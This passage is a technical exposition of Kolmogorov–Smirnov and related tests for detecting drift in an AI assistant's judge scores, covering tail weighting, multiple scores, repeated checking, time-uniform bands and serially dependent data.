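Simulation with refitting also works for a beta distribution. Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008), in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*, found that skipping the refitting makes the test far too cautious and that larger samples do not help. Parker (2013), in *A comparison of alternative approaches to sup-norm goodness of fit tests*, compares two analytic remedies: adjusted thresholds, and a transformation of the error curve that makes the test distribution-free again.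 Pipelines that standardise each day's scores by that day's own mean and spread have the same problem, though less obviously, and also erase any change in the mean or spread before the test begins.

Fitting the curve to the old reference scores causes a different error. The window no longer influences the fit, but the curve may have the wrong shape. If it is off by 0.03 at the median, at least 21% of unchanged days will raise an alarm with a window of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.043. With a window of 10,000, nearly all of them will. The operator can avoid both problems by keeping the 10,000 reference scores, which take up almost no storage, and running the two-sample test.

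### Rare behaviour

Suppose that 1% of the assistant's answers are harmful, that the judge gives these the lowest grades, and that an update doubles their share to 2%. The Kolmogorov distance between the old and new distributions is then 0.01. Even if the reference distribution is known exactly, the threshold 1.358/√n doesn't fall to 0.01 until the window holds about 18,400 scores, or 18 days of traffic. The test reaches 80% power slightly earlier, at about 17,000 scores, because chance variation can push the measured distance above the true one. With a window of 1,000 scores, the doubling raises the daily probability of an alarm only from 5% to 7%. If the reference distribution is instead estimated from 10,000 scores, the threshold stays above the true distance however long the window, because it can't fall below 0.0136.

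A test that counts harmful answers does far better. In 1,000 answers the operator expects 10 harmful ones, and an alarm set at 16 or more has a false alarm rate of 4.8%. After the rate of harmful answers doubles, the alarm goes off 85% of the time.

The difference arises because the bridge's variance, u(1 − u), is 0.25 at the median and 0.0099 at the first percentile, but the band has the same width everywhere. A band wide enough for the median also contains gaps at the first percentile that would be very unlikely without drift. Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, give an extreme case. The reference distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and 500 of 200,000 observations exceed one million. Any one of those 500 would show that the data did not come from the reference distribution, yet the distance is 0.0025 and the p-value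 is 0.16.

Some changes make an alarm less likely than no change would. According to *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011), this can happen when the two samples differ in size. In the paper's example, a test at the 5% level detects a difference only 4.5% of the time.

### Giving the tails more weight

Anderson and Darling proposed in 1952 to divide the gap by its standard deviation, so that a deviation counts according to how unusual it is at that point. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2012), in *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, derived the large-sample distribution of the largest such ratio,

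K = max √n |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| / √(F(x)(1 − F(x))),

taken over the range where F(x) lies between about 1/n and 1 − 1/n. The result is a bridge with equal variance everywhere. For 1,000 scores the 5% threshold is 3.439. The following table converts it into the gap needed for an alarm at different points, assuming a known reference distribution. The last column is for an operator who picks that one point in advance.

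| Where the distributions differ | Plain band | Equal-weight band | One point chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.043 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| 10th percentile | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 1st percentile | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The equal-weight band is more sensitive below the 19th percentile and above the 81st, but its threshold is a quarter higher at the median. In the harmful-answers example, it detects the doubling within a day with at least 44% probability and needs about 2,100 scores for 80% power.

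Chicheportiche and Bouchaud's threshold rises to 3.529 for 10,000 scores and 3.651 for a million, and would keep growing without bound, though extremely slowly. The normal approximation is also poor near the ends of the range, where only one or two scores are expected, and it fails altogether outside the range. If the operator took the maximum over all x, a single score in the lowest 0.007% of the reference distribution would set off the alarm, which happens on 7% of unchanged days. A score in the highest 0.007% would do so equally often. Goldman and Kaplan likewise find that this weighting makes the tails too sensitive, and they instead give the test at each ordered score the same false alarm rate. To keep the overall rate at 5% with 1,000 scores, their formula has to limit each point to about 0.1% in each direction.

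The better-known Anderson–Darling statistic averages the weighted squared gap instead of taking its maximum:

A² = n ∫ (Fₙ(x) − F(x))² / (F(x)(1 − F(x))) dF(x).

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends the Anderson-Darling statistic, A², for financial returns, which typically depart from a normal distribution in the tails. A² is less useful when the change affects only a very small share of the scores, because it averages differences over the whole distribution. On days with no change, A² averages 1, and its 5% threshold is 2.49 when the reference distribution is known. With 1,000 scores, doubling the harmful share adds only about 0.4 to A².

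Dümbgen and Wellner (2014), in *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, look for a compromise. They start from a band by Owen that measures the discrepancy between Fₙ(x) and F(x) with a likelihood ratio, which remains accurate when the expected counts are small. Owen's band is narrow in the tails but too wide in the middle, and Dümbgen and Wellner subtract a correction that shifts some of the precision back. Their constants for 500 observations give these widths:

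| Band, 500 observations | Upper limit for F below the lowest score | Half-width at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Owen | 0.011 | 0.075 |
| Dümbgen and Wellner | 0.022 | 0.065 |

The refined band is therefore almost three times as precise as the plain one at the extreme and only 8% less precise in the middle. This is a good trade-off for an operator who wants one general alarm. They also show that no valid band can do much better in the far tail, because a window of n scores cannot rule out behaviour that occurs about once in n answers.

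Kuiper's test adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other, which helps when scores spread out both ways. If an update opens a gap of 0.04 among the low grades and an opposite gap of 0.04 among the high ones, the Kolmogorov distance is 0.04, below its threshold of 0.045, but Kuiper's statistic is 0.08, above its threshold of 0.058. The test doesn't help detect the harmful answers, because they open a gap in only one direction.

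The recursion of Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev also gives exact p-values for Kuiper's test and for any choice of weights, so an operator can use them even when there are ties or the approximation is poor in the tails. But if the operator can name the harm in advance, counting harmful answers is still the most powerful option. The operator can split the false alarm rate between the count and the band, with 2.5% for each. An alarm at 18 or more harmful answers then detects the doubling 70% of the time, while the band's threshold rises only from 0.043 to 0.047.

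### Outputs with more than one score

An operator may want to monitor an answer's grade, length and refusal probability together. For two scores, the distribution function F(x, y) is the share of outputs whose first score is at most x and whose second is at most y. The alarm threshold is then no longer distribution-free, because the variation of the empirical distribution function depends on how the two scores are related. Replacing each score with its rank in the reference distribution makes each one uniform but does not change that relationship.

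Three cases show how much this matters. Suppose the operator applies the usual 5% threshold to the largest gap between the two-score functions.

- If the two scores always rank the answers identically, the second adds nothing and the false alarm rate is 5%.
- If they are independent, the largest gap is at least as large as the gap for either score alone. The false alarm rate is therefore at least 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.
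- If they rank the answers in exactly opposite order, the condition "at most x and at most y" picks out an interval of the first score. The largest gap over all intervals is Kuiper's statistic, which exceeds the threshold 32% of the time.

The first and last cases differ only in the direction of one scale, which would make no difference in one dimension. Reshuffling whole outputs, with their scores kept together, still gives a valid test, but the threshold must be recomputed for each data set. A general formula for the threshold is hard to find. Chicheportiche (2013) ran into this problem when trying to test models of pairs of stock returns, and describes it in *Non-linear Dependences in Finance* as unsolved and known to be difficult.

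Most operators therefore return to one dimension. The first way is to reduce each output to a single score, as in the running example. This keeps the threshold and all its guarantees, but the alarm cannot detect a change that leaves the score's distribution unchanged. If the judge rewards fluency and an update makes the assistant's medical advice less accurate, the grades may not change. Improvements on some topics can also hide deterioration on others.

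The second way is to test each score separately. With five scores, the *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by five and tests each at 1%, which raises the threshold from 0.045 to 0.054. The probability of any false alarm is then at most 5%, however the scores are related. The threshold grows slowly enough that the correction is practical even for embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With 1,000 coordinates, the threshold is 0.076. False alarms also accumulate when the same score is tested on many days.

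Seldon's alibi-detect library offers this correction and a less strict one, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged features. When nothing has changed, every flag is false, so the second method also keeps the probability of any alarm at the chosen level if its assumptions about the features hold. It has more power than the stricter correction when several features have changed. For high-dimensional data, Seldon recommends reducing the dimensions before testing. For text, Seldon cautions that a test on embeddings no longer measures drift in the text alone, because the embedding model's training determines which differences appear in the embeddings.

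Testing each score separately misses any change in how the scores are related. Suppose that 10% of requests are dangerous and the assistant refuses exactly those. After an update, it answers every dangerous request and refuses the same number of harmless ones. The shares of dangerous requests and refusals are both still 10%, so neither test can detect the change, however long the window. A single score for whether the assistant handled each request correctly would fall from 100% to 80%.

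They also miss small changes spread over many coordinates. Take 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates and shift each by 0.075 standard deviations in the same direction. Every coordinate then shows a true gap of 0.03, far below 0.076. The average of the coordinates shifts by 2.4 of its own standard deviations, a gap of 0.77 that could be detected with a window of a few dozen answers. But the average would miss a shift that raised half of the coordinates and lowered the other half by the same amount. An operator can use the data to choose a suitable combination of coordinates, for instance by training a classifier to tell recent outputs from old ones, but must then run the test on outputs not used to make that choice.

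## What repeated checking does to the false alarm rate

With a threshold of 0.045, the operator in the running example has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, and runs a test every midnight. If the scores are independent and nothing changes, the operator can expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms in 30 days and about 18 in a year. The probability of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, criticised many earlier drift detectors for repeating tests in this way without proper adjustment.

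### Average run length and total false alarm probability

The *average run length* is the average time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent and each has a false alarm rate of α, the average run length is 1/α tests, or 20 days in the example. Waiting times vary widely, and just over half of operators would have their first false alarm within 14 days. Ackerman and colleagues note that one false alarm per 100 observations may seem acceptable on a short test stream, but is probably far too many if each alarm leads to retraining a model. To average 1,000 days before the first false alarm, the operator would have to test at the 0.1% level, with a threshold of 0.065.

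Industrial quality control usually sets alarm thresholds by average run length, the average number of checks before a false alarm. An alarm set this way will eventually go off even if nothing changes. Kojadinovic and Verdier (2020), in *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series*, instead limit the probability of any false alarm during the whole monitoring period, following a 1996 proposal by Chu, Stinchcombe and White. Average run length suits an operator who investigates each alarm and then carries on, but an auditor whose single alarm could get a service suspended needs a limit on the probability of any false alarm.

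The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, this time across days instead of scores. For 30 tests, the operator runs each at 0.05/30, or 0.17%. The cost is modest because the tail of the Kolmogorov distribution falls so steeply. With k tests and a total false alarm probability of α, the constant that replaces 1.358 is

λ = √(ln(2k/α)/2),

which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k. The following table applies it to 30 days of monitoring with windows of 1,000 scores and a total false alarm probability of at most 5%.

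| When the operator tests | Number of tests | Constant | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on a day chosen in advance | 1 | 1.358 | 0.045 |
| Every midnight | 30 | 1.883 | 0.062 |
| Every hour, on the latest 1,000 answers | 720 | 2.266 | 0.075 |
| After every answer, on the latest 1,000 | 30,000 | 2.646 | 0.088 |

Even if the operator tests after every answer, the threshold less than doubles. If the operator also monitors five scores instead of one, the midnight threshold rises from 0.062 to 0.069.

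Even with a threshold of 0.062, a large gap of 0.12 will almost certainly trigger the alarm on its first full day, but small changes take longer to detect. For a gap of 0.05 near the median, the daily probability that the observed gap at that point exceeds the threshold falls from 62% to 23% when the threshold rises to 0.062.

### Dependence that the monitor creates

Two common practices make the tests depend on each other even when the scores are independent.

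Tests on overlapping windows are not independent. If the operator tests the latest 1,000 answers every hour and about 42 new answers arrive each hour, successive windows share about 958 answers. Their gaps at any given x then have a correlation of 0.96, so a second false alarm is likely an hour after the first.

Ackerman and colleagues simulated a simple case of overlapping tests. They drew 100 observations from a normal distribution with mean zero and tested at the 5% level whether the mean was zero, first on the initial 20 observations and then again after adding each new one, for a total of 81 tests. In 10,000 repetitions, 23% of the sequences produced at least one false alarm, compared with an expected 98.4% for 81 independent tests. However, the average number of false alarms per sequence was 4.1, about the same as for independent tests, so sequences with any false alarms had about 18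 on average.

The Bonferroni correction remains valid when windows overlap, because it adds up the probabilities of the individual false alarms, but it is stricter than necessary. In the simulation, testing at the 0.5% level kept the total at 3.6%, whereas the correction would have required 0.06%. This result does not make sliding windows safe to use without any correction. The hourly windows include all the midnight windows, so hourly testing over 30 days is at least as likely as daily testing to produce a false alarm.

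The other practice is to reuse the reference sample. If chance put too many low scores into it, every later window will seem to have too few. The gaps of two separate windows at the same x share the reference sample's error, which contributes the 1/m to the factor 1/n + 1/m in the variance of each gap. The correlation between them is therefore

(1/m) / (1/n + 1/m) = n/(n + m).

This is only 0.09 with 1,000 scores in the window and 10,000 in the reference sample, but it is 0.5 if the two samples are the same size.

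Reusing the reference sample does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it concentrates them among operators whose samples are unrepresentative. Across all operators, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is therefore slightly below 79%, and the average run length is slightly above 20 days. But each operator has only one reference sample. If it holds 1,000 scores, the threshold rises to 0.061, and there is a one in 20 chance that the sample differs from the true distribution by 0.043 or more at some point. If that point is near the median, at least 13% of days without drift will raise an alarm for as long as the operator keeps the sample. The best protection is a reference sample much larger than the window.

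### An experiment with 30 days of monitoring

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, a study from July 2026, measured false alarms under daily monitoring. It simulated 30 days without drift using the Adult Income data, which has about 30,000 census records with 14 features. The five detectors were the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the Population Stability Index, two kernel methods that compare all features together, and a classifier trained to tell new records from old ones. The study tested ten batch sizes from 50 to 500 records and repeated each configuration with five random seeds.

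Its clearest finding is that the Population Stability Index, with a fixed cut-off of 0.2, raised fewer alarms as batch size increased. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 with batches of 100, on 1.6 with batches of 200 and on none with batches of 300 or more. Ba criticised fixed cut-offs for this dependence on sample size.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov results are harder to interpret. Across all batch sizes and seeds, the tables add up to 11 days with a false alarm out of 1,500, or 0.7%. A single test at the 5% level should give about 75 such days, and testing 14 features separately at that level should give more. Many of the features are categorical, and the resulting ties make false alarms rarer, but probably not by this much.

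The paper's tables contradict its further conclusion that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and both kernel methods, the rows with and without the correction are identical at every batch size, down to the standard deviations. Most likely, the change in significance level never took effect, and the low counts suggest that some correction may have been active in both versions. The paper gives the corrected level as 0.05 divided by 14 features, "≈ 0.007", but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036. It also reports that the correction reduces sensitivity, but its table of detection rates has no corrected rows.

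Even a working version of this correction would not have accounted for repeated checking, because it divides the 5% by the number of features, not the number of days. The false alarm rate would still be up to 5% each day.

The study also drew its unchanged batches from the reference data, so they resemble the reference more closely than new data would. With batches of 500 records drawn from 30,000, this lowers the variance of the gap by at most about 3%. Random draws from a fixed data set also exclude dependence between records and ordinary day-to-day variation, so the reported rates are a best case for a live system. The study provides useful evidence about fixed cut-offs, but little about how much a correction helps.

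### Fixed-time bounds and harmless shifts

An older experiment isolates the effect of repeated checking more cleanly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, drew independent yes/no observations with a mean of 0.6 and computed the usual lower confidence bound for the mean, which should be too high 10% of the time. The bound matched that rate at any one sample size fixed in advance. They then recomputed it as the data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, and counted every sequence in which it was too high at least once. The share of such sequences quickly passed 10%. A bound designed for continuous checking stayed within its limit.

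Podkopaev and Ramdas also considered monitoring without an end date. The plain Bonferroni correction doesn't work there because the number of tests to divide by is unknown. The operator can instead use a stricter level at each test, so that the levels add up to 5% over an infinite number of tests. One option is to halve the level each time, and another is to make the level of the ith test proportional to 1/i². In the running example, the threshold on day 30 would be 0.116 with halving and 0.078 with 1/i². After a year, they would be 0.38 and 0.094. With halving, the threshold soon becomes too high for the alarm to be useful. In the researchers' simulations, even the 1/i² levels gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous checking.

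Their main argument was that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts. The users of a model may change without making its answers any worse, and a test for any change in distribution would still raise an alarm. They therefore chose a loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerance, and raised an alarm only when

lower bound on the current loss > upper bound on the original loss + tolerance.

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, and each bound gets half of the permitted error probability. In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only shifted and similarly transformed images consistently caused an alarm, although this distortion was arguably the mildest to a human eye. The method requires correct labels for at least some of the new data. In the running example, the judge's grades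 could replace these labels if the judge is stable.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) gives another reason for a tolerance. With enough data, a test can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which is too small to justify retraining the model.

It is easy to allow for small changes when using the Kolmogorov distance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02. If the true distance between the old and new distributions is within it, the observed distance can exceed 0.02 only by the sampling error. The band of ±0.051 from Underwood and Paillusson limits this error with 95% probability, even when the distributions differ. In a single test, a change within the tolerance therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm set at 0.071 (0.02 + 0.051). The tolerance is for the size of a change, not its harm, so a large improvement would still raise the alarm.

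### Testing every possible change time

Daily windows divide the data at midnight, whereas an update can take effect at any moment. After k scores, the operator could instead try every possible division into an earlier and a later part and take the largest difference:

R = maxⱼ [j(k − j)/k^(3/2)] supₓ |F₁:ⱼ(x) − Fⱼ₊₁:ₖ(x)|,

where F₁:ⱼ is the empirical distribution function of the first j scores and Fⱼ₊₁:ₖ that of the rest. *On the Weak Convergence of the Function-Indexed Sequential Empirical Process* (2024) traces this kind of statistic to work by Gombay and Horváth in 1999. The factor in front prevents divisions with only a few scores on one side from dominating the maximum, because their differences are mostly noise.

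The Brownian bridge describes one empirical distribution function at one time, so it cannot give a threshold for R. The threshold requires the joint behaviour of the error curves at all times. Take the uniform values U = F(X) again and, for a fraction s of the k scores, define

Kₖ(s,u) = (1/√k) Σ (1{Uᵢ ≤ u} − u), summed over i ≤ sk,

where 1{Uᵢ ≤ u} is 1 if Uᵢ is at most u and 0 otherwise. As k grows, this random surface approaches the *Kiefer process*, a Gaussian surface with mean zero and covariance

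Cov(K(s,u), K(t,v)) = min(s,t) × (min(u,v) − uv).

The first factor is the covariance of Brownian motion, and the second is the covariance of the Brownian bridge. At a fixed time s, the surface is a Brownian bridge multiplied by √s. At a fixed level u, it changes over time like a Brownian motion, because each new score adds an independent contribution.

For a division at j = sk, the weighted difference inside R equals Kₖ(s,u) − sKₖ(1,u). Its limit has covariance (min(s,t) − st)(min(u,v) − uv), so it behaves like a bridge in both directions and is zero along all four edges. *Strong approximations for the p-fold integrated empirical process* (2016) calls this limit a tied-down Kiefer process. The limit does not depend on the distribution of the scores, so R has a distribution-free threshold as long as the scores are independent and do not tie.

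The same reasoning applies to other testing schedules, and the operator doesn't need the limit to find a threshold. For hourly tests over 30 days, the operator can generate 10,000 uniform random numbers as a reference sample and 30,000 more as live scores, compute the largest of the 720 distances, and repeat this thousands of times. The threshold is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. The simulation accounts for the overlap and the reused reference sample, and the threshold should lie between about 0.062 and 0.075, the Bonferroni thresholds for daily and hourly tests.

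Kojadinovic and Verdier adapt R to monitor scores as they arrive. They consider only divisions after the end of the reference sample, since the operator has already accepted those scores as normal. For each division, all earlier scores count as reference scores, so the reference sample effectively grows as long as nothing changes. They choose the thresholds by simulation so that every step has the same probability of a false alarm, given that none has occurred before. For a total of 5% over 30 steps, this probability is 1 − 0.95^(1/30), or 0.171%, almost the same as Bonferroni's 0.167%. Unlike Bonferroni's, the simulated thresholds take the dependence between steps into account. Kojadinovic and Verdier also add a weight that can favour recent divisions, which speeds up the detection of some changes.

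The procedure has a fixed end date. A related method by Ross and Adams has no end date and is designed to achieve a chosen average run length. It also tests every division of the data, with thresholds that rise over time. Ackerman and colleagues applied it to an image classifier's confidence scores to detect a type of image missing from the classifier's training data.

### A band for all times at once

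A *time-uniform* band holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator may check it after every score and stop whenever they like. The idea is easiest to follow for a single value x. Let p = F(x), let Sₜ be the number of the first t scores that are at most x, and choose a number λ > 0. Define

Lₜ = exp(λ(Sₜ − tp) − λ²t/8), with L₀ = 1.

Lₜ can be thought of as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that low scores are more common than p. If p is correct, an inequality that Hoeffding proved in 1963 bounds the average of exp(λ(1{X ≤ x} − p)) by exp(λ²/8). Each new independent score therefore multiplies the wealth by a factor whose average is at most 1. A process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is called a *supermartingale*.

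Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how far such a process can rise if it is never negative:

P(Lₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

A gambler who plans to stop on reaching 20 coins still has an expected wealth of at most one coin, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This bound covers all future checks, so it requires no correction for their number.

Taking logarithms turns the limit on wealth into a limit on the error. With 2.5% for each direction, the following holds at all times with at least 95% probability:

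|Fₜ(x) − F(x)| < ln(40)/(λt) + λ/8.

λ determines when the bound is tightest relative to Hoeffding's bound for a single check. With λ = 0.172, both have a half-width of 0.043 at t = 1,000. At t = 100 the half-width is 0.24, compared with 0.136 for Hoeffding's bound, and at t = 10,000 it is 0.024, compared with 0.014. It never falls below 0.021, however much data arrives.

Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, remove this floor and extend the bound to all x. They divide time into periods that grow geometrically, allot each period a share of the 5%, and apply an inequality for the whole empirical distribution function within each one. For independent scores, they obtain

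supₓ |Fₜ(x) − F(x)| ≤ 0.85 √((log log(et) + 8.12)/t) for all t ≥ 1,

with at least 95% probability. The logarithms are natural ones and e is their base. Like Massart's inequality, the result holds at every sample size and for every distribution, including those with ties.

| Scores so far | Half-width for one check at that time | Half-width for all times |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one day) | 0.043 | 0.086 |
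| 30,000 (30 days) | 0.0078 | 0.016 |
| 365,000 (one year) | 0.0022 | 0.0046 |

The time-uniform band is about twice as wide throughout, and the ratio grows extremely slowly. Some growth is unavoidable. Smirnov proved in 1944 that, for a continuous distribution, the largest error keeps returning to about √(log log t/(2t)). This shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√t, so an operator who checked the threshold 1.358/√t forever, or the same threshold with any other constant, would eventually get a false alarm with certainty. The band's leading factor of 0.85 is not far above the smallest possible value, 1/√2 or about 0.71.

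An operator who delays the first check can use a slightly narrower band. If checking starts at 1,000 scores, Howard and Ramdas's formula gives a half-width of 0.077 at that point instead of 0.086.

### Late changes

The time-uniform band covers all scores since monitoring began, so it is good at detecting small changes present from the start. With a reference sample of 10,000, the operator can split the 5% false alarm rate equally between the reference sample's error and the live scores. The threshold is then 0.104 after one day and 0.031 after 30 days. A gap of 0.04 present from the first day would probably trigger the alarm within the month, but a daily test with a threshold of 0.062 would not detect it reliably.

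A late change takes longer to detect because the old scores dilute it. If an update after 100 days opens a gap of 0.12, the gap in the accumulated data a day later is only 0.12/101, or about 0.001. The following table shows how long the accumulated gap takes to reach the threshold, ignoring chance variation.

| Day of the update | Days until the accumulated gap reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
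| 100 | 24 |
| 365 | 69 |

A daily window would almost certainly detect the same change on the first full day, even after a Bonferroni correction for a year of tests raises its threshold to 0.073.

One remedy is to start a new time-uniform test every day and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Lorden's 1971 result that if each test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length of the combination is at least 1/δ. With δ = 0.1% and a new test each day, the average run length is at least 1,000 days. If the operator started a new test after every answer, the same δ would guarantee an average of only 1,000 answers, or one day.

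When the reference distribution is known, each of these daily tests has a half-width of 0.099 after its first day and 0.018 after its 30th. A plain daily test with the same average run length has a constant threshold of 0.062, so it is better at detecting a sudden gap of 0.08. If a gap of 0.03 persists, the plain test has only a few percent chance of raising an alarm each day, while the test that started on the day of the change should detect the gap after about 11 days.

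Bastian and Kutta (2025), in *TWIN*, combine short and long windows in a single test. They show that the detection delay of many common detectors that rely on an initial reference sample can grow in proportion to the time before the change. For every possible window length ℓ, their detector compares the most recent ℓ scores with the reference sample, or with the first ℓ scores on record when ℓ is larger than the reference sample. Short windows are noisier, so they need a larger gap to raise an alarm. For a change of a given size, its delay grows only with a power of the logarithm of the time before the change. One version uses empirical distribution functions, with a threshold that comes from the Kiefer process and is distribution-free for independent, continuous scores.

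## How dependence changes the limit and the false alarm rate

All the thresholds so far assume independent scores. In live traffic, one user may ask ten related questions in a row, and a difficult topic may dominate an hour, so a score often helps predict the scores near it. A distribution-free threshold doesn't protect against this dependence, because "distribution-free" means only that the threshold holds whatever the shape of the distribution of individual scores.

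Positive dependence usually raises the false alarm rate, sometimes to more than half of all tests, even when the test is distribution-free. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a language model's uncertainty about each successive token, or word fragment. It finds correlation between neighbouring tokens in about a fifth of 18,705 generated sequences. The paper concludes that this correlation reduces the test's power somewhat, but it wrongly infers that the test still controls false alarms because it is distribution-free.

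### The covariance of the error curve

Suppose that all scores still follow the same continuous distribution F, and that the relation between two scores depends only on how far apart they are. Replace each score by its uniform value U = F(X), as before. For two scores t places apart, let

Cₜ(u,v) = P(U₀ ≤ u and Uₜ ≤ v).

This function, called a copula, describes the joint distribution of the two scores without reference to the shape of F. If the scores are independent, it equals uv.

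The covariance of the empirical distribution function at two points is the sum of the covariances of all n² ordered pairs of scores, divided by n². The n pairs that match a score with itself contribute min(u,v) − uv each, which gives the Brownian bridge. At each gap t there are n − t further pairs in each direction, and under independence they contribute nothing. Keeping them, Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, obtained

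Cov(Fₙ(x), Fₙ(y)) = (1/n)(min(u,v) − uv)(1 + Ψₙ(u,v)),

where u = F(x), v = F(y) and

Ψₙ(u,v) = Σₜ (1 − t/n) [Cₜ(u,v) + Cₜ(v,u) − 2uv] / (min(u,v) − uv), summed over t = 1, …, n − 1.

Ψ is the sum, over all gaps between two scores, of how far their joint distribution departs from independence. Dependence multiplies the variance of the share of scores at or below a point u by 1 + Ψ(u,u), which is called the *variance inflation* at u.

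Even very weak dependence matters if it extends across the whole window. If the events "this score is below the median" have an average correlation of only 0.001 across all pairs in a window of 1,000 scores, the variance at the median doubles.

### When the limit is still Gaussian

The error curve √n(Fₙ − F) still approaches a Gaussian curve if the dependence between scores dies out quickly enough. *Mixing* conditions define how quickly it must do so. The strong mixing coefficient α(t) is the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)| over all events A that depend on scores up to some position and all events B that depend on scores at least t positions later. It lies between 0 and 1/4, and it is zero if the later scores are independent of the earlier ones.

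Billingsley proved an early theorem of this kind in 1968 under a stricter condition called φ-mixing, in which a coefficient φ(t) limits how much any past event can change the probability of an event at least t steps later. The theorem requires φ(t) to fall fast enough that the sum of t²√φ(t) is finite. This requirement excludes even the simplest Gaussian time series, because a sufficiently extreme score now makes a high score almost certain at any given later time. In *The Asymptotic Distribution Theory of the Empiric CDF for Mixing Stochastic Processes*, Gastwirth and Rubin (1975) introduced a weaker condition that covers such series and proved that the limit is still Gaussian.

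Later work relaxed the requirements further. Coulibaly and Sangaré (2025), in *On the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem for real-valued empirical functions*, report that under strong mixing, Yoshihara (1975) needed α(t) to fall at least as fast as t⁻ᵃ for some a above 3, and that Rio lowered this to a above 1, which is optimal. Wu (2018), in *Empirical processes of dependent random variables*, replaces strong mixing conditions with a different definition of short-range dependence and obtains a Gaussian limit with the usual √n scaling.

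The limiting curve is zero at both ends, like the Brownian bridge, but its covariance is (min(u,v) − uv)(1 + Ψ(u,v)), where Ψ varies with the kind of dependence. No single threshold therefore works for every kind of dependence. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud add that no general method gives the distribution of the largest gap for an arbitrary covariance, so it usually has to be estimated by simulation.

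In *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025) call ignoring serial dependence a common misuse of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Their example is a 2019 study of performance variation in high-performance computers that used the two-sample test without explaining whether or how it accounted for dependence.

### A Gaussian autoregression

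In a first-order autoregression, each value keeps a fixed fraction of the previous one and adds fresh noise. Take normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. The correlation is then 0.25 at a gap of two, 0.125 at a gap of three and, in general, ρₜ = 0.5ᵗ. The variance of the average score grows by a factor of

1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3.

The factor at the median is smaller. For two normal scores with correlation ρₜ, the probability that both lie below the median is

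Cₜ(½,½) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρₜ)/(2π).

Subtracting 1/4 and dividing by the variance of a single event, also 1/4, gives a correlation of (2/π) arcsin(ρₜ) between the two events. The correlation is 0.333 for neighbours, 0.161 at a gap of two and 0.080 at a gap of three. The correlations sum to 0.654 over all gaps, so the variance inflation at the median is 1 + 2 × 0.654, or about 2.3.

Multiplying the variance of the whole bridge by 2.3 gives a quick approximation of the false alarm rate. The threshold of 1.358 then corresponds to 1.358/√2.3 = 0.895 on the scale of an ordinary bridge, and Kolmogorov's series gives a 40% chance of exceeding that. An alarm with a stated false alarm rate of 5% would go off on two in five days on which the model's behaviour had not changed.

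This approximation overestimates the false alarm rate for the Gaussian autoregression. It stretches the bridge, which makes the curve rougher as well as larger, and a rougher curve is more likely to cross the threshold. The dependence in this series only adds broad, smooth swings to an ordinary bridge, and these are smaller near the ends. A numerical calculation with the actual covariance gives a false alarm rate of about 21%.

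In another series with the same correlations, the approximation is exact. Suppose that each score repeats the previous one with probability 0.5 and is otherwise a fresh draw, as might happen if the service caches its answers. The correlation at gap t is again 0.5ᵗ, but now

Cₜ(u,v) = 0.5ᵗ min(u,v) + (1 − 0.5ᵗ)uv.

The variance inflation is 3 at every point, so the limit is exactly a Brownian bridge with three times the variance. The false alarm rate is 57%, almost three times that of the Gaussian series, but an operator who measured only the correlation between scores could not tell the two series apart.

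A longer window doesn't help in either case. The variance inflation stays the same as n grows, so the threshold and the typical error shrink at the same rate. A stricter threshold helps less than it would with independent data. The Bonferroni threshold of 0.062 for 30 midnight tests is meant to keep the false alarm rate of each test at 0.17%. With the Gaussian autoregression in both samples, the rate is about 4% per test, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is roughly 70% instead of 5%. Dependence increases the false alarm rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter.

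The same calculations apply to the token sequences, where the median correlation between neighbouring tokens was 0.061 and 15.8% of sequences had a correlation above 0.3 in absolute value. If correlations decay geometrically, as in these two models, a correlation of 0.061 would raise a nominal 5% false alarm rate to between 6% and 8%, which is tolerable. A positive correlation of 0.3 would raise it to between 12% and 27%.

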